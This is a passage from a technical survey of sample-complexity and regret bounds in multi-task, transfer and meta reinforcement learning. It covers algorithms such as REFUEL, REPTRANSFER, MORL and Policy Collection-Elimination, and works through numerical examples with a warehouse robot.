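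Their algorithm first explores the common dynamics without rewards. It then builds a policy that visits all feature directions, and plays it for K episodes in every environment. From the observed rewards, it makes a rough table of weights, extracts the d strongest directions by singular value decomposition, and fits d numbers per environment by least squares. Finally, it plans with the estimated rewards. For a subspace error of δ₀ ≤ 0.1, the resulting policies are within about H√d₀ × δ₀ of optimal, provided that K is at least of order

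d(n + d₀)d₀² / (δ₀²σ²ζ⁴).

Here σ is the smallest non-zero singular value of the table of weights, and ζ ≤ 1 measures how evenly the exploration policy covers the features. The number of episodes per environment seems to grow with n, but σ² can also grow with n. If the environments' weights are spread evenly over the d directions, the two effects nearly cancel, and K falls until n is about as large as d₀.

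The theorem doesn't show that sharing helps in this setting, though, because the rewards are noiseless. With 100 known features, an agent can find the 100 weights of one environment exactly by solving 100 equations, which takes about 100 well-chosen episodes without sharing. For n = 100 and d = 2, the joint bound requires more than 80,000 episodes per environment, even with the most favourable σ and ζ. Sharing might help with noisy rewards or with fewer than 100 episodes per environment, but the theorem covers neither case.

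Bai, Romberg and colleagues (*Accelerating Multi-Task Temporal Difference Learning under Low-Rank Representation*, 2025) met a similar difficulty in a simpler problem, estimating the values of one fixed policy under many reward functions. Since the tasks share their dynamics and policy, the values have rank r if the rewards do. After every update, their algorithm keeps only the leading singular directions of the table of estimated values. They prove that the squared error shrinks like (ln t)/t after t updates, the same rate as learning each task separately, and r doesn't appear in the bound. The method did better than separate learning in their simulations, but they leave open whether the low rank provably speeds it up.

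### Exploration through diverse tasks

The algorithms so far all explore using bonuses or optimistic estimates. In practice, people often use ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent follows its current policy but sometimes takes a random action. In a single environment, this can take exponentially many samples. *Sample Efficient Myopic Exploration Through Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that it can be sample-efficient when the agent learns many different tasks at once.

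A robot starts at one end of a hallway, 100 cells from a pad, and has 100 steps per episode. If its current policy goes the wrong way, it reaches the pad only by moving forward by chance 100 times in a row, which has probability at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Now suppose there are 100 tasks, with the pad 1 cell away in the first, 2 in the second, and so on up to 100. In every task, the robot picks one of the 100 current policies at random and follows it for the whole episode, occasionally taking a random action.

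If the robot has solved the tasks up to cell 59, the policy for cell 59 takes it there, and one random step forward finds the pad at cell 60. Xu and colleagues set the probability of a random action at step h to 1/(h + 1). The robot therefore makes no random move in the first 59 steps with probability 1/60, then takes a random step forward with probability 1/122. It also has to pick the right policy out of 100, so its chance of finding the pad is about 1 in 730,000 per episode. The expected waiting times for all 100 tasks add up to at most 69 million rounds of 100 episodes each, compared with about 10³⁰ episodes for the last task alone.

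On these bounds, an algorithm with exploration bonuses would still need fewer episodes. At the rate of SAH/ε² for rewards that sum to at most 1, it needs about 2 million episodes per task at ε = 0.1, or 200 million to learn all the tasks separately. Still, diversity makes simple exploration feasible, which may help explain why it does well in practice. Hindsight experience replay, a common method for robots with many possible goals, similarly reuses an episode played for one goal as data for another.

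The general theorem for linear MDPs requires all tasks to have the same features and transition probabilities. For every feature and every step, there must also be a task that rewards only that feature at that step, which takes 50 tasks when d = 5 and H = 10. Some policy must also reach every direction of the feature space to a degree b > 0. The total number of episodes is then of order n³H³d²A/(ε²b²), or 12.5 billion/(ε²b²) with n = 50 tasks and A = 4 actions. The proof works forward through the episode, using good policies for the tasks that reward step h, plus some random actions, to collect the data that the agent needs for step h + 1.

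### The assumptions behind the bounds

REFUEL's guarantee requires realizability for the shared φ and for every environment's μ. An environment with a different φ does not by itself violate this, because any n low-rank environments share the feature map that lists all of their features one after another. The restrictive assumption is that the shared map is short. If half of the warehouses have one set of five features and the other half have a different set, they share a map with ten. For the robot with many environments, REFUEL's count then rises from 60 million to 456 million per environment, and it would be better to treat the two halves separately.

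If no candidate fits exactly, part of the loss remains however long the agent learns. Hu and colleagues show that an error of I in the shared features' one-step predictions adds at most H√d₀ × I to the loss in every episode. With H = 10, d₀ = 100 and I = 0.001, this is 0.1 per episode, out of a possible 1. Their lower bound contains the same term. A larger class of candidates is more likely to contain an exact fit, and pooling makes such a class more practical because the log|Φ| term is divided among n environments.

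The bounds also assume exact solutions to the optimization problems. REFUEL has to find the most likely combination of φ and n μ's, and then the n policies that collect the most bonus. Cheng and colleagues suggest neural networks for the first problem, but gradient descent may stop at a poor solution, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. Hu and colleagues say that no efficient implementation of their algorithm is known. Lu and colleagues assume an exact solver in their proofs but use gradient methods in their experiments.

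Finally, all the environments must have the same states, actions and episode length. The state space in a low-rank MDP can be infinite, so it can include all possible camera images, even if each warehouse produces only some of them. Sharing then helps only if the class Φ connects the images from different warehouses, for instance because it contains only networks that represent a pad the same way under any lighting. If Φ allows every combination of separate maps for each warehouse's images, log|Φ| grows in proportion to n, and pooling the data does not reduce the number of samples needed.

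## Upper bounds for reusing learned features in a new environment

REFUEL returns a feature map that is accurate on average over its training environments. If the company opens another warehouse and the robot keeps this map, learning only the new warehouse's own parameters, its problem is close to a linear MDP with known features. For H = 10, A = 4 and d = 5, the bounds quoted so far for a loss of one reward out of ten are 1.25 million episodes with known features and 290 million without them.

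But the learned map is not exact. The new warehouse might also combine the features in a way that no source did, or take the robot to states that the source data hardly cover.

### Targets that are mixtures of the sources

Cheng and colleagues exclude new combinations with a linear-span condition. There must be fixed coefficients c₁, …, cₙ, none negative and none above a constant C, such that

P(s′ | s, a) in the target ≈ Σᵢ cᵢ Pᵢ(s′ | s, a)

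for every state and action, with an error of at most ξ in total variation. Since probabilities add up to 1, the coefficients must also add up to 1 when ξ = 0, so the target is a weighted average of the sources. If moves succeed with probability 0.9 in one source and 0.8 in another, a target with 0.85 meets the condition and a target with 0.95 does not.

The same weights, applied to the learned source models, give a model of the target that is linear in the learned features. Its error at a given state and action is at most ξ plus the weighted sum of the sources' errors there. To bound those errors, Cheng and colleagues multiply the average error ε three times. The errors of n sources can add up to nε. If some policy in each source reaches every state with density at least κ, going from the states that policy visits to all states equally costs a factor υ/κ, where υ is the uniform density. Finally,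 they assume that the error at any single state and action is at most C_R times the uniform average. The learned features therefore fit the target with an error of at most

Δ = ξ + C × C_R × (υ/κ) × nε.

The assumption about C_R is strong. With a million camera images and four actions, a model could be completely wrong about one image-action pair and right about the rest. Its largest error would then be four million times its average error.

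### Coefficients that depend on the next state

Agarwal, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Benefits of Representational Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, drop the assumption about C_R and weaken the span condition. Their coefficients may be negative and may vary with the next state:

μ(s′) in the target = Σᵢ αᵢ(s′) μᵢ(s′).

The condition implies that any state the robot can reach from a given state and action in the target is also reachable from the same pair in at least one source. For example, suppose one source warehouse is dark, another with the same floor plan is bright, and the new warehouse is dark in the left aisle and bright in the right. Fixed coefficients of 1/2 would predict a mixture of dark and bright images in both aisles. Coefficients that depend on the next state can give the dark source a weight of 1 for images of the left aisle and the bright source a weight of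 1 for images of the right. Negative coefficients also allow targets outside the range of the sources. For example, sources at 0.9 and 0.8 can produce a target of 0.95, since 0.95 = 1.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.8.

This flexibility can lead to large errors in the target when the coefficients are large. Suppose moves succeed with probability 0.90 in one source, 0.89 in the other and 0.5 in the target. The coefficients must add up to 1 and give 0.5, so they are −39 and 40. If the learned features fit each source with an error of 0.001, the error in the target can reach (39 + 40) × 0.001 = 0.079. With sources at 0.9 and 0.1, both coefficients would be 1/2 and the error would be at most 0.001. The bound is larger in the first case because two nearly identical sources contain little information about the direction in which they differ, and the target lies far along that direction.

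Rare states cause the same problem. If an image is a thousand times as likely in the target as in the only source that contains it, its coefficient is about 1,000. Agarwal and colleagues measure the coefficients in absolute value, using α_max, the largest coefficient, and ᾱ, the sum of each source's largest coefficient. The success probabilities of 0.90 and 0.89 give α_max = 40 and ᾱ = 79. If the target is a weighted average of the sources, ᾱ = 1.

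### REPTRANSFER

Their algorithm, REPTRANSFER, needs generative access to the sources but only online access to the target:

1. In each source, it explores without rewards and fits a low-rank model. It then practises inside that model, which takes no more real samples, until it has a policy that covers every direction of the feature space.
2. For every pair of sources i and j, it runs source i's exploratory policy up to some step and notes the state and action. It puts source j's simulator in that state, takes the action and observes the next state. It then puts source i's simulator in this new state, takes a random action and records the outcome.
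3. It fits one φ and n separate μ's to all the recorded transitions together, as REFUEL does.
4. In the target, it keeps φ fixed and runs the algorithm that Jin and colleagues designed for linear MDPs. Working backwards from the last step, this algorithm fits d weights by least squares to predict the value of the next state. It adds a bonus for feature directions it has seldom tried, and then plays the best-looking actions.

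Step 2, which Agarwal and colleagues call cross-sampling, prepares the features for the mix of states in the target. Under the span condition, some source's simulator could produce any state the robot meets in the target, one step after a state-action pair that the exploratory policies cover. Trying all source pairs (i, j) therefore tests each source's model on the states that every other source produces.

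This works only because the states at one step come from transitions at the step before, and those transitions have the same features. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the analogous assumptions are not enough for supervised learning, where inputs can come from any distribution.

With K episodes in the target, REPTRANSFER's regret is of order

ᾱH²√(d³K),

compared with H²√(d³K) when the agent knows the true features. The only difference is the factor ᾱ, and the number of episodes needed for a given average loss grows with its square. The robot's 1.25 million episodes become 5 million when ᾱ = 2, as in the half-dark warehouse, and 7.8 billion when ᾱ = 79.

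The cost in the sources is enormous. REPTRANSFER's bound on the number of simulator samples per source is

A⁴α_max³d⁵H⁷n²K/ψ² × (log|Φ| + n log|Υ|),

where Φ and Υ are the sets of candidates for φ and μ, and ψ ≤ 1/d measures how well the best exploratory policy covers the features. For the robot with two sources, K = 1.25 million and the most favourable α_max and ψ that a half-dark warehouse allows, this is about 10²¹ before the logarithms. It also leaves out step 1, for which the bound is of order A⁹d¹⁶H²²/ψ⁴ episodes, or 10⁴¹. These figures are useful mainly because they do not contain the number of states. In the experiments, which a later section describes, the learned features cut the number of target episodes by a factor of ten or more.

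### Errors that are small only on average

Earlier analyses of linear MDPs with imperfect features assume the error is small at every state and action, but fitting a model to data controls only the average error over the states in the data. A single badly modelled state is enough to make the earlier regret bounds vacuous.

The usual proof, like OMERM's, relies on optimism, which requires the estimated value of every state to be at least its true value. The estimate for a badly modelled state can be too low, and no bonus of reasonable size corrects it. Agarwal and colleagues instead prove that the estimates are nearly high enough on average over the states that the optimal policy visits, so a bad estimate in a state that this policy almost never reaches does little harm.

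Their Theorem 3.2 (2022) bounds the regret by the order of

dH²Kε + ᾱH²√(d³K),

where ε is the largest average error that any policy can encounter in the target. The first term grows in proportion to K, so imperfect features cause a loss that never goes away. For the robot, ε = 0.001 allows a loss of 0.5 in every episode, out of a possible 10. To keep this term below the other one, ε has to be about 1/√K, and the number of source samples therefore grows in proportion to K.

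### Why the sources need simulators

Agarwal and colleagues also prove that REPTRANSFER's assumptions are not enough if the agent can only play episodes in the source environments. Their counterexample has two steps and two rooms. The robot starts in either room with equal probability. In room 1 the left door leads to a pad, and in room 2 the right door does. The two source warehouses have the same rooms and doors, but one is dark and the other is bright.

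The set Φ contains two candidate maps. The correct one gives each room the same features in the dark and in the light. The other pairs dark room 1 with bright room 2, and dark room 2 with bright room 1. In the dark warehouse the robot sees only dark images, and both maps separate the two rooms. Both also separate them in the bright warehouse, where the wrong map only swaps the names of the rooms. The maps fit all the data equally well, however many episodes the robot plays, so any algorithm picks the wrong one with probability at least 1/2.

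In the target environment, each room is dark half the time and bright half the time. With the wrong map, the robot takes the same door in dark room 1 and bright room 2, and one of the two choices is wrong. It earns 1/2 on average, while the optimal policy earns 1.

A simulator resolves the ambiguity. The agent puts the bright image of room 1 into the dark warehouse's simulator, goes left and finds the pad, which shows that the image belongs with dark room 1. The theorem also applies only to agents that observe states through the learned features and the rewards. A robot that used the raw images could still learn the target from scratch, but it would gain nothing from the source environments.

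Agarwal and colleagues give a condition under which ordinary episodes are enough. In every source, any policy that covers all feature directions must also visit every raw state and action with some minimum probability. The dark warehouse, for example, would have to show bright images too. Under this condition and a limit on how concentrated the target's states can be, the target regret is the same as before, and the number of source episodes is polynomial in the inverse of the minimum probability. But with a million images and four actions, that probability is at most one in four million, so the bound depends on the number of states again. Agarwal and colleagues consider the condition too strong for most practical problems and leave open whether a weaker one would be enough. Cheng and colleagues make a similar assumption with κ, which lets REFUEL's features transfer without a simulator.

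### How many source samples large coefficients require

Sam, Chen and Yu (2024), in *The Limits of Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Latent Low-rank Structure*, study how much of the increase in sample complexity from large coefficients is unavoidable. They write the target's features as combinations of the sources' features, using the bases that keep the coefficients small, and call the largest coefficient the transferability coefficient α. With a single source, α is at most 1. With several sources, α can be arbitrarily large, for instance when the sources' features are almost parallel and the target's are perpendicular to them. Adding another source never increases α, because the new source's coefficients can be zero.

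An agent provably needs on the order of α² source samples to benefit from transfer. The proof constructs two transfer problems whose optimal source values differ by at most 1/α for any state and action, but whose target features are perpendicular. Detecting a difference of 1/α takes about α² samples. An agent with fewer has a constant probability of learning features that are no better than a random guess. Using those features would lose a fixed amount of reward in every target episode, so the agent should ignore the sources.

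The algorithms of Sam and colleagues match this α² dependence. If we count REPTRANSFER's factor ᾱ as part of its source sample complexity, as Sam and colleagues do, its bound grows as α⁵. At α = 40, α⁵ is about 100 million, while α² is 1,600.

The improvement in α has drawbacks. Their algorithm for low-rank MDPs needs no set of candidate maps and no exact solver, but its source bound, α²dn²SAK, includes the number of states, S. Its target regret, √((dnH)³K), also grows with the number of sources, n. Each source may have its own d features, and the algorithm keeps all dn because it cannot determine which ones matter without seeing the target. For a given average loss, the bound on target episodes is a million times as large with 100 sources as with one. If the sources' features overlap, the algorithm can discard the redundant ones, but this requires A times as many source samples.

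### What remains to learn in the new environment

Cheng and colleagues bound the loss in the target for an agent that plays K episodes there and for one that has K recorded episodes. Their rewards add up to at most 1 per episode. The agent knows the reward function, which comes from a class with about p parameters and need not be linear in φ. Up to logarithmic factors, the loss is at most of order

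- HdΔ + H√d max(d, √p)/√K for the agent that plays,
- [H√dΔ + H max(d, √p)/√K]/√ρ for the agent with recorded data,

where ρ ≤ 1/d measures how evenly the recorded data cover the learned features. When Δ is small and p is about d, both rates match the ones for known features. At a loss of 0.1, the robot needs 1.25 million episodes if it plays and 250,000/ρ if it uses recordings, which is also at least 1.25 million. A reward function with 100 parameters raises the first figure to 5 million.

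To be negligible, Δ has to be about √(d/K), which is 0.002 for the robot. Because Δ contains nε, the number of episodes needed in each source grows with n². With 100 sources, REFUEL's bound comes to about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ episodes in each, even if C, C_R and υ/κ are all 1. The robot saves about 290 million episodes in each new warehouse, so under these bounds, training on the sources would reduce the total number of episodes only after about 50 billion new warehouses. The bounds show that transfer can move most of the experience to the sources, which is useful when source data already exist or are easy to collect. They are probably loose, but they do not show that transfer reduces the total amount of experience.

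### Recorded data from the sources

*Offline Multitask Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Ishfaq, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm, MORL, that uses only recorded episodes from the sources. MORL fits one shared φ and a separate μ for each of the n sources, then plans in each source with a penalty for actions the data cover poorly. To reach an average model error of ε, it needs about (log|Φ|/n + log|Ψ|)/ε² samples per source, where Ψ is the set of candidates for μ. Learning each source separately needs (log|Φ| + log|Ψ|)/ε². If log|Φ| is 10,000, log|Ψ| is 100 and there are 100 sources, pooling reduces the numerator from 10,100 to 200.

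Ishfaq and colleagues then study the case where the robot explores a new warehouse before it knows where the pads are. With accurate features, H⁴d³/ε² episodes are enough to plan well for any reward function given later. At ε = 1 out of 10, this is again 1.25 million episodes. The bound doesn't depend on the number of actions, although an agent that starts without features can't avoid that dependence. This transfer result relies on Cheng and colleagues' assumption about C_R and requires the recorded data from every source to cover every state.

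Recorded data rarely cover all states evenly. Bose, Du and Fazel (2024), in *Offline Multi-task Transfer RL with Representational Penalization*, point out that if a guarantee relies on one error bound for all states, one unexplored state in one source can make it useless. They instead estimate the error separately for each state-action pair. For each source, their method computes the share of recorded pairs whose features lie within some distance of the given pair's features, using the candidate feature map that gives the lowest share. A larger distance includes more pairs but less similar ones, so the method balances the two effects. The result is an "effective occupancy density" D(s, a), and the bound on the error of the transferred features is proportional to 1/√D(s, a).

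Good coverage in some sources only partly makes up for poor coverage in others. Bose and colleagues' condition for small errors everywhere involves the harmonic mean of the sources' densities, which low values dominate. If nine sources each have 20% of their records near a pair and the tenth has 1%, the harmonic mean is 7%, while the ordinary mean is 18%. If the tenth has no records nearby, the method has to search farther away in that source, which adds error.

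In the target, the algorithm subtracts this error estimate and the usual penalty for scarce target data from the values it computes. The bound on its loss requires the sources to cover both the states that the target's optimal policy visits and the states in the target's recordings, because the agent fits its weights on those recordings. The target recordings must also cover the optimal policy.

Bose and colleagues also derive a rate for well-explored data. With N episodes per source, the source data contributes a factor of N^(−1/(4d)), so halving this factor when d = 5 takes about a million times as much data. Their corollary multiplies it by 1/√K for K target episodes. That can't be right in general, because the loss would then approach zero with a single target episode and enough source data. In their main theorem the two errors add, so a small loss requires plenty of both source and target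 data.

### Environments that differ in a few entries

All of these results lose accuracy when the target does not quite fit the sources. In Cheng and colleagues' online bound, a mismatch of ξ = 0.01 adds Hdξ = 0.5 to the robot's loss, which is at most 1, and more target episodes do not reduce this added term.

Chai, Chen and Yang (2025), in *Transition Transfer Q-Learning for Composite Markov Decision Processes*, study a mismatch that the agent can learn. They assume that it knows two long lists of features, φ for states and actions and ψ for next states, and that

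P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ(L + S)ψ(s′).

L is a matrix of low rank r that the source and the target share. S is a sparse matrix with at most s non-zero entries, and only e entries differ between the source and the target. For example, two warehouses might have the same floor and robot, but one might have a sticky patch that affects a handful of feature combinations. The count e does not depend on the size of the changes.

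Their algorithm, UCB-TQL, first estimates L and the source's S from K₀ source episodes. In the target, it keeps these estimates and fits only a correction with at most e non-zero entries, updating it after each episode and choosing actions optimistically. With enough source data, its regret is of order √(eH⁵K), regardless of the length of the feature lists. Without a source, their bound is of order √((r + s)H⁵K). Both expressions omit constants that depend on the scale of the features.

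With r = 5, s = 500, e = 20 and H = 10, reaching an average loss of one reward out of ten takes about K = 2 million target episodes with transfer and 50 million without. Transfer also requires about (r + s)K source episodes, or a billion.

The theorem also limits how many entries of S can be non-zero, because otherwise the agent could not separate S from L. The limit is proportional to the length of the longer feature list divided by r³. For r = 5 and s = 500, that list must have at least 250,000 features, even if the remaining constants are 1. Chai and colleagues suggest that other patterns, such as differences confined to a few rows or columns of the matrix, might suit some problems better.

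## Regret bounds when the agent can practise in the new environment

The transfer algorithms bring learned features to a new warehouse. An agent that has seen many warehouses drawn from D can also bring knowledge of which warehouses are common. Suppose it plays K episodes in one environment M drawn from D, without seeing which environment it is. M stays the same throughout, unlike in a latent MDP, where every episode can bring a different environment. OMERM has to fix its policy in advance, but this agent can change its policy after every episode, so we can reasonably compare it with M's own optimum. Its Bayesian regret is

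E[Σₖ (max V(π, M) − V(πₖ, M))],

where πₖ is the policy it plays in episode k, the sum runs over the K episodes, and E averages over environments drawn from D and over chance events during learning.

### A short list of possible environments

The simplest case is a D with only a few environments. Brunskill and Li (2013), in *Sample Complexity of Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a tutoring program that teaches one student after another. Each student belongs to one of a few types, such as honors, standard and remedial, and each type learns differently. At first the program knows neither how the types learn nor which type a student is. Their agent makes one long run in each environment instead of many episodes, and they count the steps at which its policy is more than ε worse than the optimum. It works as follows:

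1. In each early environment, the agent runs E³, a standard algorithm for a single environment, which explores first and then exploits what it has learned.
2. It groups the environments whose estimated rewards and transition probabilities are close, and pools the data within each group. Each group yields one model.
3. In each later environment, it keeps a list of the models that could still be right. After every step it compares the outcome with each model's prediction, and it strikes out a model once another has predicted clearly better.
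4. It treats a state-action pair as known if it has tried the pair often enough, or if all the remaining models agree about it. Once a single model remains, every pair that the pooled data describe well is known, and the agent plays that model's best policy.
5. It adds the new data to the matching group.

Identifying an environment takes far fewer samples than learning it. If moves succeed with probability 0.9 in one type of warehouse and 0.7 in the other, fifty moves are usually enough to tell them apart. To learn the floor from scratch, the robot would have to try each of its 80 square-move pairs many times.

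The agent needs to explore more widely than it would just to behave well in the current environment. Otherwise, it might finish without visiting the states that distinguish one type from another, and its data would be useless for later environments. E³ therefore first explores every state-action pair just enough to tell the models apart, then aims for the accuracy that a good policy requires.

The proof assumes that any two environments differ by at least a known gap Γ at some state-action pair, and that the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited average number of steps, called the diameter. The agent must then run for on the order of diameter × SA/Γ² steps in each environment. With success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, Γ² is 0.08, and crossing a four-by-five-square floor takes up to ten steps on average. The robot therefore needs about 10 × 80/0.08 = 10,000 steps in each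 warehouse, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Every environment must also have at least some minimum probability, so that it is likely to turn up in the early phase. With three types of student and a minimum of 0.1, the chance that any type is still missing after 41 students is at most 4%. Under these assumptions, Brunskill and Li prove that the agent makes substantially fewer mistakes in total than if it learned each environment alone. It also does no worse than E³ in any single environment, up to logarithmic factors, because it falls back on E³'s exploration when the list doesn't help.

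### Policy Collection-Elimination

Ye and colleagues drop the gap and the diameter, and allow infinitely many environments as long as we can list them one by one. Their algorithm, Policy Collection-Elimination (PCE), collects policies instead of models. For a given K, it sets a tolerance of 1/√K and prepares a list:

1. It draws n environments from D. In each one it learns a nearly optimal policy, and then it estimates the value of every policy in every sampled environment.
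2. A policy covers an environment if its value there is within the tolerance of two numbers: the value of that environment's own policy, and the value the policy has in the environment where the agent learned it.
3. PCE picks the policy that covers the most environments, sets those environments aside, and repeats this until it has covered all but a share 3/√K of the sample. It stores each chosen policy with its value.
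4. If the list is too long for a sample of n environments to be reliable, it doubles n and starts again.

In the new environment, PCE plays the policy with the highest stored value and tracks its average return. If the average differs from the stored value by more than the tolerance plus the error expected from chance, PCE deletes the policy and moves on to the next.

When PCE tries a policy from the list and it achieves its stored value, that value is at least close to optimal, because the policy that suits the environment is still on the list and has no higher stored value. If the policy falls short by g, PCE needs about 1/g² episodes to detect the shortfall, which adds about 1/g to the regret. A policy that lasts t episodes therefore adds at most about √t, and L policies that share K episodes add at most about √(LK) in total.

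The length of the list depends on C(D), the smallest number of environments whose total probability is at least 1 − 1/√K. The regret of PCE is at most of order

√(C(D)K) × log K + C(D),

if the total reward of an episode is at most 1. Without pre-training, the best rate is √(SAHK), which is the same as the earlier SAH/ε² episodes. C(D) thus takes the place of SAH, and the number of states disappears.

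If D is uniform over m environments, C(D) is about (1 − 1/√K)m, and it equals m once K exceeds m². If the probability of environment i is proportional to e^(−λi), the environments after the j-th have total probability e^(−λj), and C(D) is about log K/(2λ). The table gives C(D) and the average loss per episode, √(C(D)/K), omitting constants and logarithms.

| Distribution | C(D) at K = 10,000 | Average loss | C(D) at K = 1,000,000 | Average loss |
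|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 equally likely warehouses | 50 | 0.07 | 50 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 equally likely warehouses | 990 | 0.31 | 999 | 0.032 |
| Infinitely many, each half as likely as the one before | 7 | 0.03 | 10 | 0.003 |
| Infinitely many, each 1% less likely than the one before | 459 | 0.21 | 688 | 0.026 |
| Robot without pre-training (SAH = 800) | – | 0.28 | – | 0.028 |

Having the list of possible warehouses is no better than learning from scratch when it contains 1,000 equally likely ones. If the probabilities decay rapidly, however, a distribution D over infinitely many warehouses is easier than a list of 50.

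Pre-training takes on the order of C(D)K environments, and the proof's formula gives about 12 million for the half-as-likely distribution at K = 10,000. In each one, the agent needs a policy within 0.005 of the optimum, which takes 32 million episodes at the single-environment rate. Ye and colleagues are considering robots that practise in a simulator, where episodes are easy to run. Estimating the probabilities of all m environments instead would take on the order of m²K samples. For 1,000 warehouses, that is 10 billion environments rather than about 10 million.

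C(D) can overstate the difficulty. If 1,000 warehouses differ only in aisles that the robot never needs and in which of four equally distant corners holds the pad, four policies are enough for all of them, but C(D) is still 990 at K = 10,000. Ye and colleagues leave open whether a bound could count policies instead of environments. C(D) also fails for continuous contexts such as friction, where each exact value has probability zero, so no finite set of environments has nearly all the probability.

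No algorithm can improve on √(C(D)K) in general, however much it trains beforehand. The proof uses m equally likely environments, each a row of m slot machines. In environment i, machine i pays 1/2 + Δ on average and all the others pay 1/2. Even an agent that knows D exactly starts out knowing only that one machine is better, not which one. If Δ is about √(m/K), the agent would need about 1/Δ² = K/m plays of each machine to find the good one, which uses up all K episodes. Its regret is therefore on the order of ΔK = √(mK). With m = 100 and K = 10,000, Δ is 0.1 and the regret is on the order of 1,000.

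The lower bound holds for some, but not all, distributions D with a given C(D). For example, a distribution over a thousand warehouses that share one optimal policy can have a C(D) of 990 and a regret of zero.

### What knowing D is worth as K grows

For large K, Ye and colleagues have a more discouraging result. Their Theorem 4.1 (2023) compares an algorithm that knows D exactly with one that knows nothing about it. There is a set of environments for which, whenever D has a continuous density that is positive everywhere on the set,

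lim inf (regret of any algorithm that knows D) / (regret of the algorithm that doesn't) ≥ 1/16

as K goes to infinity. Perfect pre-training thus reduces the regret by a factor of at most 16 in the long run. They conjecture that the true limit is close to 1, in which case pre-training would eventually save almost nothing.

The environments are again rows of slot machines, whose average payouts can be any numbers between 0 and 1. The uninformed algorithm is UCB, which plays the machine with the highest average payout so far plus a bonus for uncertainty. UCB needs about (log K)/Δ² plays to rule out a machine whose average payout is Δ below the best, which adds about (log K)/Δ to the regret. Averaging this over D, where tiny values of Δ are about as common as any others, gives a regret of order (log K)².

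The proof then bounds how much knowing D can reduce regret. It sets aside the environments in which another machine is within K^(−1/8) of the best, and shows that the remaining environments account for at least a quarter of the regret bound for UCB. In those remaining environments, any algorithm that does well on average over D must incur regret of at least a quarter of the UCB bound, so its average regret over D is at least 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of the full bound.

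This is because D contains a fixed amount of information, while the evidence an agent needs grows with K. Suppose the robot expects moves to succeed with probability 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance of this belief is 0.01 and the variance of a single move's outcome is 0.09, so the belief is worth about nine observed moves. That much information is valuable in the first episode but negligible after a thousand episodes.

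This doesn't contradict the guarantee for PCE, which requires D to put nearly all its probability on a limited number of environments. In Theorem 4.1 each environment has probability zero, so C(D) is infinite and the PCE bound guarantees nothing. The factor of 16 also does not carry over to finite lists of environments.

For example, suppose there are two machines, one paying 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the agent doesn't know which is which. An agent that knows that these are the only two possible arrangements can always play the machine that is more likely to be the good one. Each outcome, from either machine, shifts the odds by a factor of nine, and in the right direction nine times out of ten. The agent's expected regret stays below 0.625 however long it plays. UCB doesn't use this knowledge, so it keeps checking the worse machine. Its regret is more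 than 20 after 10,000 plays and keeps growing with log K, so the ratio of the first agent's regret to UCB's goes to zero.

The main difference between a continuous density and a finite list is how similar the environments can be. A continuous density includes pairs of machines that are almost equally good, and as K grows, it becomes worthwhile to tell ever closer pairs apart. Identification eventually ends with a finite list because there is a smallest gap between machines.

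### Environments that a test can tell apart

Mutti and Tamar (2024), in *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning*, use such a gap to replace √K with log K. They assume perfect training, so the agent fully knows all m possible environments but not which one it is in. They measure regret in the worst of the m environments instead of averaging over them. Without further assumptions, this regret still grows with √K in the worst case.

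The analysis adds two conditions. Any two environments must have a state-action pair at which their next-state distributions differ by at least λ in L1 distance, and each state must be reachable by some policy within half an episode on average. An identify-then-commit algorithm, adapted from a 2022 analysis of domain randomization, picks two of the remaining environments and finds the state-action pair where they differ most. It visits that pair repeatedly and drops the environment that explains the outcomes less well. It repeats this until one environment is left, then plays that environment's optimal policy for the remaining episodes.

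Its regret is at most of order Hm² log(mK)/λ⁴. One factor of m comes from the number of comparisons. The other arises because the agent doesn't know the way to the test site, so for each visit it may have to try the route that would be best in each remaining environment. The logarithm arises because the agent must be confident before it commits to an environment, since it would lose reward in every later episode if it chose the wrong one.

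Mutti and Tamar prove a lower bound of order Hm log K/λ, so at least one factor of m is unavoidable. Suppose each of 50 warehouses has one sticky aisle, in a different place. Any two warehouses differ clearly in some aisle, but the robot may have to try the aisles one by one. The agent with two slot machines avoids the log K because playing its best machine also gives it the evidence it needs, whereas the robot has to leave its best route to test an aisle.

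The two bounds are far apart. With m = 50, H = 10, K = 10,000 and λ = 0.4 (success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7), the upper bound is about 13 million and the lower bound about 11,500. The robot can't lose more than 100,000 in total at this K, so the upper bound is uninformative, and it remains so until K is about 1.8 million.

Better-organised environments are faster to identify. Mutti and Tamar analyse three such structures:

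- If the environments fall into k clusters of at most N each, the agent first finds the cluster and then the environment, and k² + N² replaces m². With 100 environments in ten clusters of ten, this is 200 instead of 10,000. A film service, for instance, can first find out which genre a viewer likes.
- If each test rules out a fixed share of the candidates, the number of tests replaces m². With tests that halve the list, 100 environments need about seven.
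- If a few policies collect informative data in every environment, their number replaces m². They compare this to lighting a torch before exploring a dark terrain.

### Environments that share linear features

With shared features, each environment is described by a vector of weights, and D is a distribution over these vectors. Two warehouses that are almost the same have similar weights, a similarity that a list of separate environments doesn't capture. If D is concentrated in a small region, the centre of that region is a good first guess for the weights of any new environment.

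Müller and Pacchiano (2022), in *Meta Learning MDPs with Linear Transition Models*, work this out for environments with the same rewards and the transition probabilities

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ B ψ(s′).

The agent knows the d features φ of states and actions and the d′ features ψ of next states. Only the matrix B differs between environments. The agent estimates B by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty, of strength λ, on the squared distance between the estimate and a starting guess W. It then acts optimistically within the range of plausible matrices. (λ here has nothing to do with the separation in the previous section.)

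An agent that learns each environment alone uses W = 0, and its regret bound contains the average squared size of B. If W is instead the average of B over D, the variance of B around that average replaces this term. For example, if a single entry of B has mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.05, its average square is 0.8125 and its variance is 0.0025, which is 325 times smaller. Sharing helps if the environments' values of B are close together compared with their distance from zero.

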